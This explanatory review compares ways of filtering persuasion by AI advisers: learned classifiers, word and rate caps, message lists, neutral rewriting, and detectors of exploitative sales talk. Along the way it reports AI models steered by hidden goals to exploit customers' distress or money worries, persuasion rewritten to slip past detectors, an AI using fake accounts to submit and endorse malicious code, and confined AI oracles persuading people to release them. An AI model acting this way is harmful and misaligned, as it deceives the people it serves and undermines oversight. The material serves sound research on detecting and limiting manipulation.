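People can read the policy in all of these systems. They can see which tactics it covers, notice that it doesn't cover the selective use of facts, and argue about whether it should. With a Constitutional Classifier, they can also inspect the training examples and the threshold if the supplier releases them. Sharma and colleagues say only that reading the constitution makes the classifiers' *intended* behaviour interpretable.

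People cannot audit the policy's application to a particular message in the same way. Suppose the policy contains the rule about how long a rate lasts, and the adviser writes "5%, on our usual introductory terms". Two people might disagree about whether that states how long the rate lasts. They could settle the question by adding a sentence to the policy, but they couldn't tell from that sentence how the model would treat the next borderline case, because that depends on its weights.

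The written reasoning from a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can help people find mistakes, but it isn't a dependable record of how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, found that some safety models gave verdicts that contradicted their reasoning, either marking a request safe after identifying it as harmful or blocking it after concluding it was harmless. Training for consistency reduced both errors but didn't eliminate them. Even when the reasoning and verdict agree, both may depart from the policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) includes a scoring guide for checking whether a model has applied rules that aren't in the policy, ignored rules that are, or brought in assumptions from other policies.

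People can still test the filter from outside by running a few thousand labelled messages through it and counting its errors, which is how Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate their own systems. This shows how often the filter fails on messages like those in the test, but it doesn't explain any single verdict and can't rule out a backdoor. That may satisfy a customer who mainly wants a low error rate, but not one who wants to know in advance what the filter will block.

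### From weapons to persuasion

*Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) proposed a "Manipulation Fuse", a classifier that would detect manipulation by language models. Anthropic's results make such a classifier look more achievable, but Anthropic's classifiers had an easier task.

Policy writers can specify information about chemical weapons fairly precisely. The published constitution refers to official schedules of restricted chemicals, and a grader can check whether an answer contains the details someone would need. Those details are dangerous whoever supplies them. In persuasion, by contrast, a sentence such as "The bonus account pays 5%" is fair in a full comparison and misleading on its own. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example "you promised to give it to me!", which could belong to a guilt trip or an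 innocent conversation. Nobody yet knows exactly which facts about the situation a classifier would need to tell such cases apart.

Anthropic's low refusal rate probably won't carry over either. Most of Claude's traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so it is easy to pass. The first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors. A filter for a savings adviser would constantly process sales talk, nearly all of it close to what its policy prohibits. In the earlier example with 10,000 messages, a false-alarm rate of 26% would produce nearly 2,600 wrong flags alongside 90 correct ones. The published constitution lists persuasive essays and product pitches as harmless, which is sensible for a chemical weapons filter, but a persuasion policy would have to separate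 good pitches from bad ones.

Engineers could generate training examples, but labelling them correctly is harder. Akbulut and colleagues had one language model play a participant while another tried to steer it covertly, and they also generated control conversations in which the second model only helped the participant decide. Even when the model was instructed to manipulate, most of its replies contained none of the eight cues. If engineers labelled every reply in the covert steering conversations as manipulative, the classifier would learn to flag many ordinary sentences, but labelling only the replies with cues would teach it to ignore selectively presented facts.

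The customer also has less access than Anthropic, which can run a probe that takes little compute because it operates the model it is guarding. The customer's adviser belongs to the company selling the bonus account, so the customer can't see inside it. That also rules out *CogManip*'s test for fabrication, which checks whether the model's private reasoning contains evidence for its stated claims. The customer would have to rely on an external classifier, which takes more compute to run.

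A jailbreaker sometimes has to make the model write in a strange way to hide the answer from the filter, which can make the model less capable. This loss may not help the customer much, because the savings adviser can write in plain English and leave out the fall to 1%.

The January 2026 design gave the classifier the question along with the answer, because some answers looked harmless without it. That approach should transfer well to the selected-facts message, which looks harmless to a filter that doesn't have the account's terms. If the customer's filter received those terms with each message, a model could compare the two and warn that the 5% lasts only six months. Someone would have to supply accurate terms for every product, and the filter would still miss any relevant fact that wasn't in them.

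## The case for limiting the channel instead of judging the message

Both of the cases so far assume that the filter has to recognise manipulation. Supporters of channel limits would drop that task and use rules only for things a machine can measure exactly. The savings customer's filter might have these five:

1. Block any reply longer than 50 words.
2. Release at most one reply every 90 seconds and ten replies a day.
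3. Accept messages only from the adviser's registered account.
4. Release nothing until the adviser has filled in a fixed form with each account's terms, including how long the rate lasts.
5. Tell the adviser only how much money the customer has and how many years they want to save it for.

Anyone can work out in advance what these rules will do to a message, once people have settled details such as whether "5%" counts as a word. No argument in the message can change its length, and people can apply the rules without agreeing on what manipulation is. But the rules restrict honest and dishonest advisers equally.

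These rules also let many misleading messages through. The false deadline is 21 words long and the message with the selected facts is 25, so the first rule would allow both. The fourth rule is more useful because the customer would learn, before reading any sales talk, that the 5% lasts only six months.

### Limits on WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, so it can't screen forwarded rumours for content. It limits forwarding instead. WhatsApp says that its early limits cut forwards worldwide by 25%. In 2020 it restricted much-forwarded messages to one chat at a time. 9to5Google quotes the company as reporting a 70% fall in such messages soon afterwards. These figures don't show whether fewer people believed the rumours. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) modelled an earlier limit of five recipients,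 using data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. In the model, the limit slowed misinformation considerably but didn't stop highly viral content from spreading through public groups.

WhatsApp's rules for businesses are closer to a persuasion filter. According to Meta's *About the WhatsApp Business Platform*, a business needs a customer's consent before sending them template messages, which Meta generally has to approve. It can send only templates outside a "customer service window", which opens when the customer gets in touch. It can send the same person at most one message every six seconds on average. Meta's *Messaging Limits* sets a starting limit of 250 people a day outside that window, though Meta can eventually remove the limit for businesses with good quality ratings. 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp to restrict how many messages users can send without replies* reported that Meta also planned to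 test a monthly cap on messages to people who haven't replied.

These limits work against bulk messaging, but they would barely affect a persuader who is already in conversation. Inside the window, an AI adviser can write anything. If it sent 300 words every six seconds, the customer would receive 3,000 words a minute, far more than anyone can read. Holding an AI to a human pace requires a much tighter limit.

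### An experiment that slowed an AI down

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested such a limit in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), as part of four preregistered experiments. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

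The researchers gave most of the human persuaders good reasons to try hard:

| Persuaders | Number | Pay and bonuses | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | A four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
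| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 an hour; about £10 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

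The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use results pooled across all three experiments. The selected laypeople came from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the policy positions. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. No individual human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

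The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote about 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To remove this advantage, the researchers added a constrained AI with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The unconstrained AI had beaten the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the constrained AI's lead over them was zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI also beat the constrained one by 4.2 points. Both versions held conversations of about six and a half turns, so the unconstrained one didn't win by keeping people talking for longer.

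Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's lead came largely from the volume of information it could deliver. The constrained AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants rated its arguments and how much they had learned from it about 11.8 points lower. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much, and participants found the slower, constrained AI more human.

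This is good evidence that speed and length matter, but it wasn't a test of a filter. Software imposed the delay, but the researchers set the length by asking the models for shorter replies, and the models complied only loosely. Each day, the researchers therefore changed the length they asked for, to pull a model's average back towards the debaters'. If *E* is the debaters' average, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already completed, the next day's request was

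*ℓ* = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, if the target was 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, the model would next be asked for (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The final average was 55. A single reply could still run well past 51 words, which a real cap would prevent.

The researchers also chose the limits to match debaters, not to protect anyone. They applied the length limit and the delay together, so the experiment can't show which had more effect. It also can't show what a limit of 20 words would do. Every model kept a prompt telling it to persuade by supplying information, a strategy that suits long replies. An adaptive sender might find a strategy that works better in 51 words.

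Another reason for caution is that a cap on words might protect people's actions less well than their opinions, and the savings adviser wants the customer to open an account, not just change their opinion. The researchers cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations did less to move people to political action. In their fourth experiment, where they didn't slow the AI down, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6p more.

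A follow-up survey in September 2026 suggests that the number of conversations may matter too. Among the people who responded, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. If the effect of one conversation mostly fades, a persuader might need to return repeatedly, which a limit on repeat conversations would make harder. Nobody has tested whether repetition sustains the effect.

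### When the persuader can only choose from a list

The tightest channel limit is a short list of permitted messages. Suppose the filter lets the savings adviser send only "Choose the steady account", "Choose the bonus account", "Keep your money where it is" or "I can't say". If the adviser sends anything else, or nothing, the filter delivers "I can't say". It delivers every message at a fixed time so that the timing can't carry a signal. With only these four options, the adviser can't invent a midnight deadline or flatter the customer, however clever it is.

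An adviser limited to *n* permitted messages and *t* turns can produce at most *nᵗ* different sequences of messages. With four messages, three turns give 64 sequences, which someone could read in a few minutes, but twenty turns give about 1.1 trillion. A short list of messages therefore needs a limit on turns as well.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed limiting the channel for a much more dangerous persuader, an AI that answers questions but may try to persuade people to release it from confinement. They suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permitting only shorter ones. They also warn that answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. If people trust answers of up to 5 bits (32 possibilities) and ask two AIs for 5 bits each, the combined answer has 1,024 possibilities, and each AI could supply half of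 a harmful message. They recommend checking each answer before asking for the next, and rewarding the AI for each answer separately so that planning ahead earns it no extra reward.

But a fixed list doesn't stop the adviser from choosing the wrong message. Suppose the bonus account is better for 30 customers out of 100 and the steady account is better for the other 70. Customers can't tell which group they are in, but they know how the adviser decides what to recommend, and they follow a recommendation if it is at least 50% likely to be right. The adviser recommends the bonus account to all 30 customers it suits and to 30 of the others. Half of those 60 recommendations are right, so all 60 customers follow them, and the adviser sells twice as many bonus accounts as it should.

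*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) studies what a persuader can achieve with a limited number of messages when the listener knows the persuader's strategy and updates their beliefs correctly. In this setting, the limit has no effect once there are as many messages as choices. Two messages are therefore enough for a choice between two accounts, and unlimited prose wouldn't help the adviser sell any more.

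The limit matters when there are more choices than messages. Suppose the adviser earns the same from accounts A and B, and that A is best for 30 customers, B for 20 and neither for 50. Customers move their money only if they are at least 60% sure. With two messages, "take A" and "stay put", the adviser can get at most 50 customers to move, because the 30 whom A suits must make up at least 60% of those told to take it. If it can also say "take B", it can get another 33 to move. In general, going from *k* messages to *k* + 1 can raise the persuader's payoff by at most 2/(*k* − 1) times its current value. A third message could triple the payoff, but an eleventh could add only about 22%, so removing one message from a long list does little to limit the persuader.

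Real customers don't know the adviser's strategy and don't calculate the way the model's listeners do. Fluent prose probably sways them more, so they have more to gain from a short list.

People have also found ways around restricted formats. In the 1990s, the makers of an online world for children built a tool for composing sentences from harmless words. According to Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007), a 14-year-old tester wrote something obscene about a giraffe and a bunny with it within minutes. Disney later let children in its game Toontown choose only from complete sentences, unless they had exchanged secret codes that unlocked free chat. Disney expected friends to swap the codes in person, but players shared them inside the game by arranging the furniture in their houses into numbers and letters. Those players were working together to get around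 the restriction, and the savings customer wouldn't knowingly help the adviser do that. Still, the adviser could put a phone number in any free field of a permitted message, and the filter can't limit what happens on the call.

### Facts first

Requiring an adviser to answer in a set form limits it less than a fixed list does, and some evidence suggests it could help. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested twelve language models as travel assistants. Hidden instructions told each model that the site had sponsors, and the user could choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two older OpenAI models, it fell from 53%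 to zero.

The models were asked for the table, but no format was enforced, and they filled it in honestly enough to undermine their own sales pitch. A more determined adviser could falsely enter "60 months" for how long the 5% lasts. An exact rule can check that the form contains a number, but somebody has to compare that number with the bank's published terms.

A table also has to include the right options to help. When Maier and colleagues told the same models to promote payday lenders, the ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000 conversations with a user in financial distress, and the OpenAI models in all 200 of theirs. A table comparing three payday loans would still leave out the option of not taking one.

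### Objections to a cap

The constrained AI was still as persuasive as coached elite debaters. It kept about 70% of the unconstrained AI's effect while writing less than a fifth as many words per reply. Supporters of a cap can answer that people have always had to cope with skilled human persuaders, so bringing an AI down to that level is worthwhile. This is only partly reassuring, because a company can't hire a champion debater for every customer but could easily run a slow AI in a million chats at once. A lower cap might reduce the effect further, but cutting more than four-fifths of the words removed only about 30% of it, so much of the rest may survive fairly drastic cuts.

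Some kinds of persuasion need hardly any words. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that AI sellers told to hide their intent got 40.7% of people to choose sponsored products, about twice the rate with product placement alone. In their experiments, the AI persuaded people partly by quietly underselling the alternatives. The savings adviser can also undersell alternatives in 25 words, because leaving out a fact makes a message shorter.

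A cap also removes useful information. People who talked to the constrained AI felt they had learned less, and a word limit can't distinguish true claims from false ones. A delay of 92 seconds per reply adds about ten minutes of waiting to a conversation of six and a half turns. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that withholding chatbot replies for a long period was tried but dropped because it mainly obstructed people. The paper suggests that such delays are better suited to discouraging use altogether.

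Supporters can reply that the cap applies only to the persuader. The customer could still read the full terms of both accounts, or ask an assistant that earns nothing from the sale. This reply seems right to me for savings accounts, where reliable documents exist, but it works less well for political questions, where every long explanation comes from somebody with a view. Letting customers lift the cap themselves would be risky, since the adviser could ask them to do it.

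Finally, a cap on each agent doesn't limit how much many agents can deliver together. Five advisers writing 50 words each would deliver 250 words. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a real attempt at something similar during a cybersecurity test, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 used one fake account to submit malicious code to an open-source project and another to endorse it.

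One reply is to set the limit per owner instead of per account. WhatsApp used to set its daily limit for each business phone number, but Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits* says that since October 2025 all of a business's numbers have shared one limit. Meta presents this mainly as a convenience for businesses, but it also means that a business can no longer reach more people by buying more numbers. A per-owner limit depends on knowing who owns each account, a problem that email providers have tackled with sender authentication. The customer's filter could avoid this problem by capping the total number of words it accepts from all advisers, but then a dishonest adviser could use up the allowance and leave none for an honest one.

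### Limiting what the persuader knows

The customer's fifth rule limits the information the adviser receives. Software can enforce it exactly for stored data, such as bank records, but customers may type "I'm terrified of losing this money" into the chat. A rule can remove account numbers from what they write, but removing mentions of their fears would require a judgement about meaning. The rule's benefit may also be modest, since personalisation has added little to AI persuasion in political experiments. It did, however, help the sellers studied by Salvi and colleagues.

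In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes restricting the persuader's knowledge much earlier, during training. His "datarails" would legally ban training AI models on behavioural economics and neuroscience research, including work on loss aversion, anchoring and how time pressure affects decisions. Developers would document their compliance and disclose random samples of their training data. Governments would try to extract the banned material from finished models, and outsiders could earn bounties for doing so. He would allow exceptions for some medical, public health and educational systems.

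Skladany argues that removing information from a dataset is easier than anticipating every harmful output, and he has a point about timing, because developers can inspect the data before anyone uses the model. But he concedes that an AI might discover human weaknesses from the ways people communicate. Novels, advertisements and sales scripts are full of examples, and removing them too would leave little to train on. Removing information would also leave intact much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, which seems to come from supplying many claims quickly. And a model that has never read about false urgency might be worse at filtering persuasion.

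Datarails would not strictly be a channel limit either, because someone would have to decide whether each document counts as research on human weaknesses. The judgement about content would move from the message to the training data.

### Rewriting messages in neutral language

Another proposal is to pass the adviser's messages through a second, trusted model that keeps the facts and removes the rhetoric. Dassanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, expect such paraphrasing to work best against persuasion that depends on presentation, and to do very little against deception, inducements or rational argument, which depend on what the message means. A faithful paraphrase of the false deadline would still say, more calmly, that the offer ends at midnight. The selected facts would be almost unchanged, and the 1% would still be missing.

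*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) suggests two ways to remove hidden promotion from an AI's answers. An advertising-free model can rewrite a single answer, or it can compare several answers that the AI gave under different conditions and keep only what they share. The second method fails if the promotion appears in every answer, as it probably would with an AI adviser that always has the same secret instruction.

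In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a language model replace emotive words with milder synonyms in opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. This had no effect on how much 179 Republicans trusted the headlines or how willing they were to consider the views in them. In a second experiment, the model also changed how the headlines framed the issue, and conservatives found them more trustworthy and more complete.

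Both results are a problem for a persuasion filter. People could write and audit a dictionary of milder synonyms, but substituting synonyms had no effect. The deeper rewriting worked, but it needed a language model, which brings back the opaque judgement that channel limits were meant to avoid. It also made readers more receptive. That helps if the aim is for people to consider opposing views, but it could harm a customer who trusts a misleading sales message because it now sounds balanced.

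Simulated readers are a poor substitute for people when testing a rewriting filter. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) uses neutral restatements to neatly separate the effect of a model's wording from that of its information, but it measures the effect on simulated readers' decisions. Feroz and Kunst found that all six models they used to simulate Republicans responded to the milder synonyms, which had no effect on real Republicans.

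## Whether manipulative messages carry marks a filter can recognise

Rule lists and learned classifiers work only if harmful messages differ from harmless ones in ways the filter can detect. Channel limits don't depend on this. The savings adviser's false deadline is easy to recognise from the phrase "closes at midnight". The message with the selected facts reads like an honest product description, and in experiments the messages that change the most minds often look more like the second.

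### Persuasion by volume of facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults. The design was close to that of Hackenburg's later experiments that slowed an AI down, but the political statements covered 707 issues. They again measured opinion change in points on a 0–100 scale, relative to a control group.

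Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The plainest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others added a strategy from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or framing the issue in terms of the person's own moral values. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. Moral reframing did worse than the plain instruction, and so did deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

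The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which this reference calls claim density. Strategies with a higher claim density persuaded more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of opinion change. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the exact figure is unreliable. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions in the experiments, and 75% among models that companies had trained for release.

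Claim density can't be the whole explanation. In one condition, the researchers trained a separate model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and the persuader sent the highest-ranked of at least 12 candidates. Open-weight models became 2.32 points more persuasive but made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of that gain. Still, the later experiment also suggests that the number of claims matters, since the slowed-down AI made about a third as many and lost its lead over coached debaters.

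Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average, and no tailoring method added more than one point. A filter that looked for references to someone's age, politics or stated opinions would therefore have caught little of what made these models persuasive.

The strongest strategy in these experiments was to present facts and evidence. A rule against emotional tactics would miss it, and a rule against facts and evidence would also block useful answers to customers. Limiting the density of claims is more promising. A language model's claim counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers, so a filter could probably enforce such a limit reasonably well. The rule would limit quantity, like a word cap, but it would need a learned model to do the counting.

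### What fact-checking would remove

Fact-checking looks like a better test for a filter to use, because the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, about 81% of the 466,769 claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Catching false claims might not make the messages much less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims than under the ordinary information prompt but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims did not help explain persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods seem to be more a by-product of making so many claims than a cause of the persuasion.

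The researchers estimated that an AI combining all the most effective methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, making 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. A perfect fact-checker would delete about 6.6 of those claims. If each claim adds 0.30 points, this would roughly reduce the shift by 2 points, to about 14. But the 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies, and nobody measured what happens when a filter deletes a claim. The reduction could be smaller if the AI replaced the inaccurate claims with accurate ones. It could be larger if the filter flagged inaccurate claims instead of deleting them, because people who see six corrections may stop trusting the AI's other claims.

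Fact-checking also cannot catch a true statement that misleads. *SoK* (2026), a survey of mathematical methods for checking claims, describes this as a real limit of such methods, because readers infer more from a claim than it strictly states. Exact checking does very well on arithmetic. One system in the survey, VeriFin, compares financial claims with filed company data and accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while rival systems accepted between 6 and 92 of them. It would presumably reject a savings adviser's claim if it said 6% instead of 5%, but accept the adviser's actual sentence, "The bonus account pays 5%", because it matches the bank's records.

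In *RCMN* (2026), a dataset of about 2,000 misleading public claims, 17.6% misled mainly through omission or selective presentation. Much of its evidence comes from fact-checks, so the dataset probably undercounts omissions that no fact-checker noticed.

Some omissions leave a trace in the text. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives an example from a German newspaper's report of a poll about ARD, a public broadcaster. The newspaper wrote that only half of respondents considered ARD's programmes politically balanced, while 22% thought they leaned left. It left out the 19% who thought they leaned right. The reported figures leave more than a quarter of respondents unaccounted for, which a careful reader can notice and a rule that adds up percentages could flag. The savings adviser's message contains no such discrepancy.

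### Cues and success

Perhaps a filter should look for manipulative cues, such as guilt appeals and false urgency, and ignore whether claims are true. This would protect people best if messages with more cues did more harm. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether they do in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

One group of participants read fixed information cards that favoured one side. Another talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. The third talked to a model with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or invent anything. In the policy conversations, the model instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues in more than three times as many of its replies as the other model.

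On policy, both models were more effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing views, changing their minds and getting them to sign a petition, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two models. So a filter that made a blatantly manipulative adviser discreet might have left its influence on policy opinions about the same.

Results on the other subjects complicate this. In the finance studies, where people divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, the model instructed to manipulate did better than the discreet model at strengthening an existing preference, but no better at reversing one or at getting people to stake bonus money. In health, it reversed more preferences than the discreet model did. The instructions may therefore help a manipulator in some settings, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations,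 so they can't say whether the cues were responsible.

People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while people were more likely to move when the model disparaged an outside group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. A model might also appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

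There is still a case for filtering cues. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm in itself because it undermines a person's reasoning even when it fails, and many bank customers would be glad not to receive messages that try to make them feel guilty. But the number of cues is a poor measure of a message's influence, so a filter that blocks the most cues could easily let skilled persuaders through while blocking the clumsiest.

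### Subtle rewrites

A persuader can also remove the marks on purpose. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps, using a purpose-built collection of about 65,000 persuasive texts in six languages. The human writing came from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and arguments on Reddit. Four language models used it to produce four kinds of text: a plain paraphrase, a version with subtler persuasion, one with stronger persuasion, and a new persuasive text based on a one-sentence summary.

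The same four models then acted as detectors, without any special training. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Compared with the human originals, F1 on the English texts fell by 20.42% on average for subtle rewrites. It rose by 5.33% for the stronger versions and by 9.75% for the new texts. Paraphrasing made almost no difference. Models apparently overdo it when someone simply asks them to be persuasive, which makes a careless AI persuader easier to catch than a human one. The news articles produced the widest spread:

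| Detector's F1 on news articles | Human original | Subtle rewrite | New AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Gemma and Gemini seem to handle subtle rewrites much better than the other two, but this may be only because they flag texts more readily. Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Both models' F1 scores were slightly below that. Flagging more readily keeps recall high when persuasion becomes subtle, but it would give a customer many false alarms.

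The rewriting models were told only to make the persuasion harder to detect, and they had no access to the detectors. A real adaptive sender could test many versions against a detector and keep the ones that passed.

The researchers also compared 196 features of the language. Subtle rewrites used "might" and plain statements more often than the human originals, and exclamations and rhetorical questions less often. Stronger versions used more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "best". A filter could catch some hard selling by flagging superlatives, but flagging "might" would mostly catch people being careful.

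These results don't show how much persuasive effect a message loses when someone rewrites it to pass a filter. Trained annotators checked a sample of 400 texts and agreed that nearly all of them were still persuasive and followed their instructions, but nobody tested whether the subtle versions changed readers' minds as much as the originals. If they didn't, a filter that forced persuaders to be subtle would have succeeded even if it missed every rewritten message. The detection task also covered all persuasion, not just manipulation, so flagging an honest adviser's well-argued recommendation would have counted as correct.

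### Using a customer's troubles against them

Detection works better when the target is narrower. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied company chat assistants that exploit something a customer has told them. In one case, an airline customer said money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials when it had no sales goal. When it had a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

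The researchers built their dataset in five steps:

1. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, and asked 15 language models to choose. For each model, they kept only the decisions on which it clearly and repeatedly preferred one option.
2. They made the other option the company's hidden goal, so that any rise in recommendations for it would come from the company's instruction.
3. They had the customer mention one of four situations: distress, shortage of money, lack of knowledge, or having nobody to ask. A matching message stated the opposite, for example that money was not an issue.
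4. They varied the instruction from no goal at all to a goal that the assistant had to hide.
5. Two other language models labelled all 619,600 replies. They recorded whether each reply pushed the hidden goal and whether it exploited the customer's situation, by using it as a reason or as pressure to accept.

To measure whether an assistant targeted vulnerable people, the researchers compared two increases. If *e* is the share of replies that exploit the customer's situation, then

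targeting = (*e* with goal − *e* without goal, vulnerable customers) − (*e* with goal − *e* without goal, matched customers).

When the sales goal was stated openly, it increased exploitation by the nine open-weight models 10.4 percentage points more for people short of money than for everyone else, and 6.7 points more for people in distress. The models exploited people who lacked knowledge slightly less than people who had it. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal, and 12 used distress or money worries to do it. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the goal, so this behaviour isn't inevitable.

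The hardest task for a detector was telling an exploitative push from ordinary sales talk. Half the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A detector that weighs individual words and pairs of words, the closest of those tested to a keyword list, was right about 64% of the time. Language models with no training for the task managed between 52% and 62%. Models trained on labelled examples reached 79% when they read only the reply and 83% when they also read the customer's message.

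Word-based detectors can often detect that an assistant is selling something, but they are much worse at distinguishing fair selling from exploitative selling. Their AUROC was about 85% when they had to pick exploitative pushes out of all the replies, including those that pushed nothing, and about 70% when they had to separate exploitative pushes from fair ones. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

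The customer's message matters because the same reply can exploit one person and not another. When the researchers replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite and had the replies labelled again, the label changed for 4,226 replies. On these, a detector given only the reply could do no better than chance, while one also given the customer's message was right 96.1% of the time.

The trained detectors relied on more than specific phrases. When another model rewrote the replies without giveaways such as "since you" and "given your", the detectors' AUROC fell by only 3.2 points. A rule that searched for those phrases would have caught none of the rewritten replies. This is the best evidence so far that classifiers can recognise a tactic in new wording.

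The detectors were worse at recognising a new tactic. AUROC fell from 84% to 73% when the researchers trained a detector on three of the four situations and tested it on the fourth. Assistants tend to use different arguments in different situations. They usually told distressed customers that the option would bring relief, and poor customers that its cost was a saving. A detector that has learned those two arguments may not recognise the offer of companionship that assistants made to customers with nobody to ask.

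Mistakes were also most common where they would do the most harm. With the open-weight models, the best detector missed 28.6% of exploitative pushes on customers who said money was tight, compared with 10.4% on customers who said money was not an issue. An honest assistant will also mention a customer's money worries, if only out of sympathy, so sympathetic and exploitative messages share most of their words.

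False alarms become a problem again when the mixture of replies is more realistic. In one test, 9.1% of the replies were exploitative pushes. A trained detector found 67% of them, and 65% of its flags were correct. At the same error rates, about 16% of its flags would be correct if only 1% of replies were exploitative.

Exploitative pushes were still recognisable when assistants were told to hide their goal by sounding neutral, with AUROC staying at 89% to 90%. But it became much harder to tell whether a push came from a company's secret goal or from the model's own preference. On that task, detectors trained on openly stated goals fell to 61% on open-weight models and 53% on the others, and scored 48%, about chance, on assistants told to give only plain facts. Training on a mixture that included hidden goals raised the 53% to 84%, but a filter's builders would need examples of the right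 kind of concealment.

Open-weight models pushed the company's option in 54.1% of replies when the goal was open, but in 26.2% when they had to hide it and 21.4% when they could give only plain facts. A company that wants its assistant to look neutral may have to accept fewer attempts to sell. The researchers didn't measure how many real customers would have followed the advice, so the subtler replies could still be more effective.

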